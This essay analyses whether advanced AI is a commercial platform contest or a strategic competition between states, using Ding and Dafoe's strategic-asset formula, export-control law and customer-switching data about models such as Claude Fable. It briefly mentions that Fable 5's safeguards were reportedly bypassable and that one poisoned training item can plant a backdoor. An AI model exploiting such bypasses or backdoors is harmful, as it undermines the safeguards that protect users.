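# Is advanced AI a contest between software platforms or a strategic competition between states? How to tell, and what national security interest changes

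## What is being contested, and the terms needed to judge it

Companies sell advanced artificial intelligence (AI) much as earlier companies sold operating systems, while governments increasingly treat the same systems as a source of national power. In a platform contest, firms compete, and the winner gains from network effects, switching costs or control of what others build on. In a strategic competition, states act to gain or keep power relative to other states. The same product can be part of both at once, so evidence of commercial pricing or military concern does little to decide between them.

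Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the difficulty. It is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, and the American company Anthropic sells it much like other software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Customers can also buy it through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell models of their own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says that the more expensive monthly plans include it, while subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan pay by use. Competition seems to affect what Anthropic offers. In July 2026 the company dropped a plan to remove an earlier version, Fable 5, from its subscriptions. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) attributes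 this to OpenAI's rival GPT-5.6 Sol, and maybe to Kimi 3, a Chinese model. That is one observer's guess at a motive, but responding to rivals this way is normal in a market.

Governments want the same technology. Anthropic offers vetted users a less restricted version, Mythos. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by the company, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos to only about 40 organisations because it thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for wide release. One of them was the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that other agencies were asking to join, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic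 a "supply chain risk" and the two were in court. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its stated reason was national security, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

### How a platform market works

In a two-sided market, a firm serves two groups that each want the other to be there. Microsoft's Windows is the standard example. People bought Windows computers because most programs ran on them, and developers wrote for Windows because most people had it. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that the product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. The effect is more direct on a social network, where people join to reach the other users.

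Switching costs are whatever a customer loses by leaving, such as files in the wrong format, staff who need retraining or years of photographs. A simple model shows how the two forces combine. Let *q* be the quality of a product, *n* its number of users, *b* the value that each extra user adds for everyone else, and *s* the cost of switching. A user of product A will move to product B only if

*q*(B) − *q*(A) > *b* × [*n*(A) − *n*(B)] + *s*

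Suppose A has 90 million users, B has 10 million, and each extra million is worth $1 to a customer. Customers will then move from A to B only if B is better by $80 plus the cost of switching, so a newcomer that is only somewhat better loses. Each user who joins A widens the gap, and a market "tips" when a small early lead grows this way until one firm has nearly all the users.

The result depends on people having to choose. Someone with three messaging apps on one phone can decide whether B is worth its own price and trouble without comparing its number of users with A's. Economists call using several competing platforms at once multi-homing, and markets tip less readily where it takes little money or effort. Few people in the 1990s ran two operating systems, but many programmers today can send the same request to two AI models. How far the AI market as a whole behaves this way is an empirical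 question.

Platforms can matter to states for reasons unrelated to weapons. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and later chaired a US government commission on AI, argued in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that network effects leave only a handful of large providers of any service. He concluded that many countries will rely on platforms that foreigners design and host. If such a platform becomes indispensable, its home state could threaten to withdraw it in a crisis, though Schmidt called this leverage theoretical. He also noted that Washington wanted US platforms to be strong abroad while critics wanted antitrust action against them at home. A contest between platforms can therefore contribute to a strategic competition between states, but only if a few providers come to dominate the market. A threat from one supplier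 is much weaker if a country can choose among six suppliers in four countries.

### Two meanings of infrastructure

People who call AI "infrastructure" may mean either of two things, and the policies that follow are quite different.

The economic meaning comes from the legal scholar Brett Frischmann. Frischmann (2005), in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, set three conditions:

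1. Many people can use the resource without using it up (economists say that it is "nonrival").
2. People want it mainly as an input to something else they are making or doing.
3. That something else covers a wide range of goods, including some that nobody sells.

Frischmann's plainest example is a road. Driving for pleasure is a small benefit, but most of a road's value comes from the trade, work and recreation it makes possible at either end. Ideas, lakes and the internet qualify too, and he describes all of these as platforms that others build on. This is a looser use of "platform" than the one above, because a lake has no owner trying to lock users in.

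AI models fit the conditions fairly well, except that the capacity to run them is limited. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running it takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and a chip busy with one request can't serve another. Frischmann calls this kind of resource partially nonrival and gives the example of a highway at rush hour. The operator can reduce congestion by adding lanes, charging more or keeping trucks off. Similarly, Anthropic lets subscribers use no more than half their weekly allowance on Fable models.

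The definition implies that markets serve some uses of the resource better than others. Where users turn it into private goods, Frischmann agrees with the economist Ronald Coase that competition works well enough, because users collect most of the benefit from their own customers and so will pay what the resource is worth. But a laboratory that uses a model for basic research, and produces a result everyone can read, collects very little of the benefit and can't bid for access as if it collected it all. The rest is an externality, a benefit or cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision. An owner seeking profit will therefore favour the uses that bring in more money.

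In many such cases, Frischmann recommends keeping the resource open to everyone. Rival states are not part of the definition, and open access is close to the opposite of a government withholding a technology from a competitor. Showing that AI is infrastructure in this sense therefore doesn't show that it is something states compete for.

The other meaning of "infrastructure" is physical. The OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich democracies, uses the word for AI's chips, data centres, their power and cooling, and broadband networks. These are all in particular places, so a government can, for example, stop a crate of chips at a port. Two companies also can't use the same megawatt. Claims about who "controls AI infrastructure" are usually about this physical kind, and they are little help in judging who will benefit from what people do with the models.

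### The layers of the supply chain

The economists Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), writing for the Bank for International Settlements, divide the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general models that others adapt) and applications. Hardware is worth splitting further because different countries lead in different parts of it.

| Layer | Leading firms | Where they have their headquarters |
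|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Cloud and data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba | United States, China |
| Training data | Google, Meta and other owners of large online services, besides the open web | Mostly United States and China |
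| Foundation models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | United States, China |
| Applications | Microsoft, Google and thousands of smaller firms | Almost everywhere |

Concentration varies a lot from row to row. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chip fabrication at about 90%. Memory has three major suppliers, all effectively sold out. The shortage is so bad that big customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines to go in them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. At the data-centre layer, American companies have roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10%, according to an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Applications are much less concentrated.

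Firms also differ in how many layers they occupy. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, while TSMC and ASML each mostly stay in one layer. Anthropic and OpenAI build leading models but sell little compute to outsiders, which helps explain why Anthropic sells Fable through the clouds of companies it competes with. According to *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026), many of the largest firms, especially American and Chinese ones, are spreading into more layers as they grow.

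No state leads at every layer, so "Who is ahead in AI?" has no single answer. Dominance in chips doesn't by itself show dominance in models or applications.

### Four views of the contest

One view is that states should mostly stay out of the market. In *Lessig re Frischmann*, the legal scholar Lessig summed up the general principle that governments should leave markets alone unless they have a strong reason to intervene, and that market failure isn't reason enough because governments fail too. He accepted this principle but thought it left a gap where networks are concerned. People who hold this view can accept that states are competing and still doubt that government action helps. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, calls the AI race America's to lose but also warns against heavy-handed intervention.

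A second camp sees a race between states. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarises this view in order to criticise it. In this view, the United States and China are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink people in every area. Whoever gets there first wins a permanent advantage, so America should go as fast as it can and deny China chips and technology. The argument depends mostly on the advantage being permanent. If the runner-up arrives six months later and can do all the same things, the case for taking large risks to be first becomes much weaker. The race premise also doesn't settle which policies to adopt. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts that in May 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited the need to win to justify *selling* advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

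Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND think that one race is too few. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five between the United States and China:

- **To innovate.** This is the familiar sprint to AGI. They give American firms a fragile lead of months.
- **To bring AI into national security organisations.** Here they think China's fusion of civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage, while American procurement is slow.
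- **To bring AI into the economy.** American companies excel in software, but China installs more industrial robots.
- **To build the global technology stack**, meaning the chips, data centres and standards that other countries will use.
- **To the bottom.** Both sides cut corners on safety because they are in a hurry. This is a danger to avoid, and nobody wins it.

The list is useful because its items differ in kind. On the global stack, Kahl and Mitre quote Sacks, who defines winning as 80 percent of the world using American technology. That is a market share, so here a government has adopted the goal of a platform contest as its own. The race to the bottom, by contrast, describes a shared loss, for which Kahl and Mitre recommend narrow cooperation with Beijing.

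The last view is that the contest is slow and will be decided by adoption. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, hold that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. This view comes naturally to anyone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, used across most of the economy and improving over decades. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policy fits this view better than it fits a sprint, since policymakers there concentrate on efficient models and on getting AI into use. The spending figures are consistent with that, as Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan $650 billion in 2026 alone. But China would also spend less if it couldn't get the chips, so the figures don't prove a difference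 in aims. Adoption is also a better measure of advantage in manufacturing than in hacking, where a model can do damage in the week it comes out.

### Where the race idea came from

In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Under the plan, China would keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in theory by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. The Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a "first-mover advantage". It also made "market-dominant" development a basic principle, with companies choosing the technical path. It admitted that China lagged in basic theory and high-end chips.

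So even the founding document of the state race describes a market as well. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets.

Americans took the plan as a challenge, and some had an interest in doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used the Chinese threat to fend off regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China. His notes for the hearing included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook, saying that it "strengthens Chinese companies". The argument may still be right, but because these companies benefit from it, their support is poor evidence for it.

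The British investor Ian Hogarth named the wider idea in *AI Nationalism* in June 2018. He predicted that machine learning would unsettle relations between states by creating huge businesses while destroying millions of jobs, by enabling new kinds of warfare, and eventually by speeding up science itself. He thought governments would have to act, and listed nine things they might do, from funding research to blocking foreign takeovers to nationalising companies. He expected the drastic ones to become more common. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought for £400 million in 2014, which he thought Britain would have been better off keeping independent. Conservative MPs responded by citing British Leyland, the state-owned carmaker that failed.

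Hogarth's predictions have a mixed record. Export controls on chips and models fit his general picture well. But he also predicted that the US government would spare Google and Amazon from antitrust action because of its rivalry with China, and it later sued both. He distinguished what he predicted from what he approved of, and hoped that AI would end up as a global public good.

### Important, dangerous or contested

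Much of the debate since then has mixed three subjects that the State Council covered in separate passages: AI's contribution to growth, its risks, and international competition over it.

AI's importance depends on how much people can do with it. Antibiotics are very important, yet one country's use of them takes little away from another's. AI's danger depends on what harm could follow from misuse or failure. A model that helps criminals shut down hospitals is dangerous wherever the criminals live, and two hostile governments might both want to stop it.

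For AI to be contested between states, the gain or loss must also fall on one state and not equally on its rivals. Hogarth had this in mind when he defined an arms race as competition in which the value of what each side creates depends partly on its strength relative to the other. Economists and political scientists call such gains relative gains. Even where they exist, firms may adequately protect the national interest while pursuing profit. The technology becomes a strategic asset, one that needs attention from the top of the state, only where firms won't do so.

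The June 2026 order shows how easily the questions get mixed up. It followed a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. American and foreign criminals alike could have used the bypass, but the government's restriction applied to foreigners, whether Canadian or Chinese.

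## How to test whether a technology is a strategic asset

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), the Oxford political scientists Ding and Dafoe set out a test for when firms, left alone, won't look after the national interest. David Baldwin wrote in 1985 that people had been disputing the meaning of "strategic good" for thirty years, and the dispute was still going when Ding and Dafoe began.

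### The formula

Their answer is a product of three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness, which is greater for freight transport than for high fashion. Externality is the part of the benefit or harm that individual firms or military branches neglect when they decide how much to make, buy or protect. Nationalization is the extent to which this neglected benefit or harm is rivalrous between states, falling on one state and not equally on its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

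Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors because they regard each one as necessary. One way to see why is to treat externality and nationalization as shares. Suppose a technology is worth $100 billion a year to a country, firms ignore 30% of that when they invest, and rivals gain half as much from the ignored part as the country does. The ignored part is worth $30 billion to the country and $15 billion to its rivals, which leaves the country a $15 billion annual advantage that firms don't consider when they invest. That advantage would be zero if firms ignored nothing, or if rivals gained as much from the ignored part as the country did, however large the technology's total value.

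Machine guns are the paper's example of something important that isn't strategic. American infantry platoons and armoured vehicles can't do without the M240. But most countries can easily build or buy machine guns, so the national interest requires only that the defence ministry order enough of them, without the head of government's attention. A new brewing technology could fail the test for the opposite reason. Experience might give the first brewer a lead that nobody else could close, but that lead wouldn't make any country noticeably stronger or weaker.

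Ding and Dafoe remark in a footnote that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already take all of their effects into account. That is strange if the score measures how much high-level attention an asset needs, since nuclear weapons need a lot. It makes sense if the score measures how much of that need existing arrangements leave unmet, which seems the better way to use it.

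### Three ways the gap opens

Under the cumulative logic, early leads create barriers that later entrants struggle to overcome. Aircraft engines have been like this since 1945, because developing one is very expensive and much of the skill comes from having built earlier ones. China's defence firms still lagged behind the top producers when Ding and Dafoe were writing, despite government support. A private firm entering the market would face years of losses, and its investors would consider their own eventual profits but not the country's gain from having its own engines. Stealth fighters are similar. Ding and Dafoe cite Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who argue that the know-how now belongs to whole organisations, so a rival can't get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

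Under the infrastructure logic, a strategic asset raises the output of many other national activities by more than its makers are paid for. American railways did this between 1850 and 1890. They let workers move to where the jobs were, gave factories a large enough market for mass production, and carried perishable food to distant buyers. The railway companies charged for tickets and freight, but they couldn't collect everything the farms and factories gained. This logic is close to Frischmann's economic definition of infrastructure, but it also requires the gains to stay mostly at home or among allies. Railways meet that condition because the track is in one country, while a basic advance in medicine mostly doesn't because foreign doctors can use it too.

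Armed forces also neglect this kind of gain. The German navy started work on radar in the early 1930s, and Germany had more advanced sets than Britain, but the navy shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers arrived two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but nobody sent up fighters. The British used their radar much better because they built it into a single air defence system.

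Under the dependency logic, an asset is strategic if it is essential, hard to replace, and supplied through a source or route that somebody can cut off. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, and the British naval blockade kept it from reaching Germany. Before the war, no single German importer had much reason to pay extra for a second source. Germany might have lost much earlier if its chemists hadn't found a way to make nitrates synthetically. Dependency can end suddenly, and a threat to cut off supplies gives the dependent country a strong reason to end it.

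This logic applies to things a country has to keep buying, such as nitrates for explosives, rather than things that remain useful once a country has them, such as a stealth design. AI comes in both forms. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it, but a customer who pays for monthly access can lose it.

The paper sorts its examples by which conditions they meet:

| Logic | Important, but firms and militaries manage it well enough | Important and neglected, but rivals share the effect | Strategic |
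|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, a 35-nation fusion project | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology since 1980 |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits since 1980 |

The dates are there because an asset can gain or lose strategic status. Steel lost it as production methods became standard and spread.

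Ding and Dafoe don't think their list of logics is complete. They sketch a fourth, the "poisoned chalice", for goods that a hostile supplier could tamper with rather than withhold. In AI, for example, changing a single item of training data can plant a back door for an attacker to use later.

### Oil, and Churchill's choice

Oil meets all three conditions. A handful of large firms dominated the world industry, which fits the cumulative condition. Oil also improved transport, industry and armed forces at once, and no single company or military service had reason to pay for the whole change. Countries burn so much oil that they can't easily stockpile it, so a cut-off hurts them quickly. Japan got 80% of its oil from the United States before the American embargo of 1941, which had devastating effects on Japanese forces.

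Two of these logics conflicted for Winston Churchill, who ran the Royal Navy just before the First World War. Oil-burning ships were faster and more efficient than coal-burning ones and could travel further, and a better fleet would extend the reach of the whole military. But British mines had plenty of steam coal, while oil had to come from distant countries. Calling oil "strategic" couldn't settle the matter, because its strategic importance was a reason both to switch and not to switch. Churchill switched, and in 1914 the British government bought a controlling stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to protect the supply. A government deciding whether to run its public services on a foreign AI model faces a similar choice.

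### Why a platform can be a strategic asset

Ding and Dafoe's civilian example of the cumulative logic is digital social networks from 2000 onwards. They consider the logic strong when network effects let one firm take the market, and weak when firms make modest gains from practice. So the same network effects that let one firm dominate a platform market can also make the platform strategic, because the first firm to get there takes the profits and its home country gets much of the benefit.

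Platforms exist in the arms industry too. Ding and Dafoe cite Jonathan Caverley, who compares the big American contractors that assemble weapons systems to Microsoft and its Windows platform. Each additional customer or supplier makes the weapon more valuable to everyone already in the American programme, which gives others a reason to join.

AI can therefore be both a platform contest and a strategic competition, but one doesn't imply the other. Video game consoles have network effects, but no state's power depends on them, and nitrates were strategic without being a platform. If the market for AI models turns out to have weak network effects, that removes one argument for calling the models strategic but doesn't affect the arguments from infrastructure and dependency. Even if the effects are strong, that argument also requires evidence that the models matter enough and that the gains stay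 with one state.

Social networks may also be a weaker example than the paper suggests. Ding and Dafoe list them in a table with little argument. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, passed a billion users in a market where American firms had nearly every early advantage. Strong network effects didn't keep it out, perhaps because people can easily have two such apps on one phone.

### The verdict on AI in 2021

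Ding and Dafoe applied their test to AI the year before ChatGPT came out. They found that all three logics were present and that the infrastructure logic was the most central. Drawing on economists who describe AI as a general-purpose technology, they reasoned that if AI follows the pattern of earlier ones, it will take decades and many further inventions to spread effectively. They compare AI to electricity. The steam turbine, which was crucial for getting electric power into factories, arrived about a decade after the dynamo. When gains are this widespread and late, private investors have trouble capturing most of them.

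They found that the cumulative logic applied to some uses of AI and not others. Companies such as Facebook and Amazon seemed to benefit from a cycle in which users supply data, the data improves the models, and better models attract more users. Among military uses, they expected leads in image recognition for reconnaissance to be hard to keep, because it builds directly on open civilian research. Leads might last longer in advanced weapons, where AI has to work as part of a very complicated system.

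They thought dependency had drawn a disproportionate share of the attention, partly because scholars of economic statecraft concentrate so much on trade and financial sanctions. They didn't call dependency weak, and they counted chips among the assets that meet all three conditions. But they warned that American export controls on chipmaking equipment might simply shift sales to European and Japanese firms.

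This assessment could become outdated, because it depends on AI spreading slowly and on research being open enough for others to follow, and both can change. The cumulative logic deserves more weight than this assessment gives it if owning the best model helps a company build the next one sooner, and less if good models become cheap and interchangeable.

### Older tests

Ding and Dafoe sort earlier writers into three camps. One judges a good by its military usefulness. The economist Thomas Schelling described this view in 1958 as treating goods as "only strategic if they can be used for war" or converted to that use. American export controls are based on this view. It identifies weapons and their ingredients well, but it wrongly counts machine guns as strategic and leaves out assets that mainly affect the economy.

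The military test is also less definite than it sounds, because nearly everything is useful in a long enough war. The political scientist Grinberg found in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* that Britain began the First World War by restricting exports of only 20% of the goods it eventually kept from its enemies. British planners had designed their policy for a short war, in which Germany wouldn't have had time to turn most civilian goods into military strength. The line is even harder to draw for AI. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but an essay from E-International Relations points out that AI has no such measure, because the same model can translate documents, help scientists and pick military targets. Almost any capable model therefore passes the military test, which makes the test of little use for distinguishing between models.

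The substitutability camp asks whether a country could manage without a good. Norrin Ripsman and Jean-Marc Blanchard devised a four-part "strategic goods test", which Ding and Dafoe consider exemplary, for trade between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Ripsman and Blanchard identified the goods essential to defence and economic well-being, then asked whether substitutes could have softened a cut-off. This method works well for finding goods such as nitrates, but it misses railways and aircraft engines, whose strategic value doesn't come from the risk of losing a supplier. Writers in this camp also rarely require the harm to be rivalrous. If a natural disaster cut the oil supply of two countries at war by about the same amount, both would suffer but neither would gain an advantage over the other.

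The last camp, strategic trade theory, emerged among economists in the 1980s. They looked for industries with large first-mover advantages, high barriers to entry or big spillovers. Ding and Dafoe argue that these economists mostly ignored military matters and tended to conflate barriers with spillovers. The distinction matters for policy because a government worried about barriers may want to back one national champion, while a government hoping for spillovers will usually want the technology to spread as widely as possible.

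### Legal tests

American law has its own test in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, which dates from 2001. Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or public health or safety. It wanted disruptions to be rare, brief and limited in area.

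This definition covers dangerous failures whether they are caused by a hostile state, a criminal or a storm, so it doesn't require rivalry between states. A water system in Ohio is critical, but its users gain nothing at the expense of users in China. If AI meets the definition, it needs protecting, but that doesn't settle whether states are competing over it.

The category is also very large. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) estimates that planned rules on reporting cyber incidents will cover more than 300,000 organisations in 16 critical sectors, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. A large retailer may be one of them. An issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that the label has broadened so much over thirty years that it no longer helps anyone set priorities.

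In August 2026, AI was not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for adding it in *The Invisible Backbone*. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, by the journalist Johnson (2026), reports that designation would bring federal services and resources. Companies may therefore want it for reasons unrelated to any foreign rival. CISA's proposed method for choosing new sectors is more demanding than the statute. Besides showing that disruption would be debilitating, someone has to show that the sector is coherent, that existing rules and institutions don't manage its risks adequately, and that coordination with the government would help. The condition about existing rules is fairly close to Ding and Dafoe's externality factor, but none of the conditions covers the rivalrous part.

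Congress wrote another test for deciding what exporters may send abroad. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now in the U.S. Code, requires the president to run a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls don't already cover. Officials have to consider three things:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
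- what export controls would do to its development in the United States
- how well the controls would limit its spread to other countries

These questions are sensible, and most of the other tests leave them out. Withholding a technology gains little if foreign firms already sell the same technology. The Commerce Department office that does this work also assesses a technology's maturity, its supply chain and American leadership in it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page.

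But section 1758 doesn't define "essential," and officials don't have to show that firms would otherwise neglect the national interest. They are also deciding only whether to impose export controls, so they consider a technology with large benefits across the economy mainly as something that controls might damage. The categories of "emerging" and "foundational" technology also proved hard to apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) proposed controls on four marine toxins, officials found that the toxins might count as foundational because they occur naturally, while making and collecting them might count as emerging. The bureau decided to stop separating the two categories and concentrate on what was essential, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

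A more recent American list, in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), names 14 areas of critical and emerging technology, including AI, and presents them as a narrower set than everything important to national security. The strategy gives no scoring method, but it comes closer to Ding and Dafoe's approach by directing agencies to spend more of their research money where private investors have less incentive. This applies the externality factor to budgets rather than to the choice of technologies for the list.

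Officials also dropped data centres and advanced cloud services from the list, which previously had 18 areas, but kept supercomputing for AI. CNews' *Белый дом вычеркнул ЦОДы из списка критически важных технологий США* (2026), a Russian report, attributes the removal to the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are already spending, and adds that public anger about data centres may have played a part. The strategy gives no reason, so this explanation is guesswork. It would fit the formula well, though, because even if data centres are as important as ever, there is less for the government to fix if companies are building plenty of them anyway.

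### Objections to the formula

The factors have no agreed units. The $15 billion example works because everything in it is measured in money, but nobody can put a monetary value on Britain's advantage in using radar. Multiplying the factors also compounds errors. If each of the three might be double its true value, the result might be eight times too high. Importance also depends on a state's goals. Ding and Dafoe suggest that even Hollywood could be strategic for a state that relies on cultural influence.

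They reply that many useful concepts have grey zones (it is hard to say whether Malawi is a democracy, for example) and claim only that the formula helps with diagnosis. That seems right for clear cases such as machine guns, which obviously score close to zero on externality even without units to measure it. The formula is useful for ruling out technologies, but much less so for ranking those that remain.

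A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on what people mean by "AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation's definition includes everything from chip design to the delivery of finished services, and even the communications links between AI data centres. The White House list of AI subfields includes large language models, swarms, autonomous command and control, and methods for understanding how models work. With definitions this broad, some part of AI will satisfy each condition, even if no single part satisfies all of them. An advocate could take the score for importance from medical applications, externality from basic research and rivalry from advanced chips, then multiply the three even though they describe different parts of AI.

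Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the right level of detail is unsettled. The obvious remedy is to score each layer and each use separately, applying all three factors to the same one each time. However, the layers depend on one another. An AI chip is important mostly because of the models that run on it, so an analyst who looks at chips alone may score them too low.

The last objection is that identifying a strategic asset doesn't show that the government should intervene. Ding and Dafoe agree, and warn that officials picking winners can run over budget, attract lobbyists and crowd out private investment, and may do more damage than the market failure they meant to correct. Lessig makes the same point, that governments fail as well as markets. American practice partly allows for this objection, since being on the critical technologies list doesn't in itself restrict research or put it under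 export control, according to Stony Brook University's *Critical & Emerging Technologies* guidance for its scientists.

There is little direct evidence that using the formula makes a country richer or safer. Ding and Dafoe offer a study of America's technological rivalry with Japan as an illustration rather than proof, because too many other things affect national power. Most of their other cases had known outcomes. AI is a harder test of the formula because officials have to score it while it is still changing.

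A high score also doesn't mean that a state should try to win. The White House strategy warns against contests in which rivals can counter American moves with less effort. It also says that mutual restraint, as in the bans on biological and chemical weapons, can sometimes deny rivals an advantage and save money for other things.

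## How far the AI market behaves like a platform market

Ding and Dafoe's cumulative logic requires early leads to last, and network effects are one reason they might. Whether AI models have strong network effects depends on how customers behave, and by late 2026 companies had published enough usage and sales figures to check. If AI is a platform contest, five things should hold:

- Customers stay with their supplier when a better rival appears.
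- Most customers use one supplier.
- The supplier with the most users pulls further ahead.
- Prices stay well above costs.
- Governments are minor customers.

### A worked example of switching

With price included, a customer stays as long as

switching cost + network benefit > rival's advantage in quality and price

Two hypothetical customers show how much the result can vary. A programmer pays $24,000 a year to send requests to a model through an API, the interface that lets one program call another. A company pays $180,000 a year for an AI assistant inside its office software, where it also keeps its files and 40 automated workflows. A rival offers to serve each customer for half the price. The company also thinks the rival's answers are better and values the improvement at $60,000 a year.

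| Over one year | Programmer | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on price | $12,000 | $90,000 |
| Gain in quality | $0 | $60,000 |
| Rival's total advantage | $12,000 | $150,000 |
| Switching cost | $1,600 | $170,000 |
| Network benefit of staying | $0 | $40,000 |
| Total reason to stay | $1,600 | $210,000 |
| Decision | Leaves | Stays |

To switch models, the programmer only has to spend two days testing, and it makes no difference how many other people use the same model. A 7% discount would have been enough to justify switching. The company, by contrast, would have to spend $120,000 rebuilding its workflows and $50,000 of staff time on retraining, and it would lose the convenience of sharing templates with suppliers who use the same software.

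Over two years the calculation favors switching, because the company pays the switching cost only once. The rival's advantage would be $300,000, against $250,000 for staying. But the company would need to believe that the rival will stay ahead for two years, which is a lot to assume in AI. Fast progress may therefore make programmers switch more often while giving companies like this one a reason not to.

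But the company is tied to the office software, not to the model inside it. If the software's owner switched to the rival's model, the company would get the better answers without moving any files, and the lab that made the old model would still lose the business.

### Whether customers move

Real programmers seem to behave much like the hypothetical one. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which thousands of teams send requests to many labs' models, and they can change models by editing one line of code. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that, among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models and three in five changed at least a quarter. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July,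 while the share of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, rose from under 1% to about 25%. Shares would not shift this fast if customers faced high switching costs.

The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 created a small natural experiment in customer loyalty. When the model returned on July 1 after a three-week suspension, its daily volume on the gateway returned to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. This is only weak evidence of low loyalty, because Fable 5 had been on sale for just a few days before the suspension and its early users had hardly had time to build anything on it.

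Vercel's customers probably switch more readily than most, since people who choose a gateway want to be able to switch. Surveys of businesses show slower movement in the same direction. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024), estimated that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% to 34% while Anthropic's doubled from 12% to 24%. Some firms had moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. By mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) put OpenAI at 25% and Anthropic at 32%. Strong network effects should have increased OpenAI's share from its initial 50%.

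Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share sale gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains this to mean that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend roughly $900, even after counting those who left. The rate mostly measures how fast AI use is growing, so it is weak evidence that customers are locked in. A customer who increased its AI budget twentyfold and gave half of the new total to OpenAI would still raise Anthropic's retention rate.

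Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. This suggests that Anthropic's customers switch models constantly, and that Anthropic keeps them by releasing the next good one. When it doesn't, growth suffers. Revenue grew 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing 145% the quarter before, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames much of the slowdown on models that were weaker than rivals'. But this is only one disappointing quarter, and revenue was still growing quickly, so the evidence is limited.

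### Market shares and the use of several suppliers

The market for models is concentrated, even though customers switch between providers. The security executive Mukkamala cites an estimate from a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88% of enterprise use of model APIs. The estimate predates the rise of cheap Chinese models on services like Vercel's. Menlo has also invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly (2025) notes, and its mid-2025 survey covered only 150 technical decision-makers.

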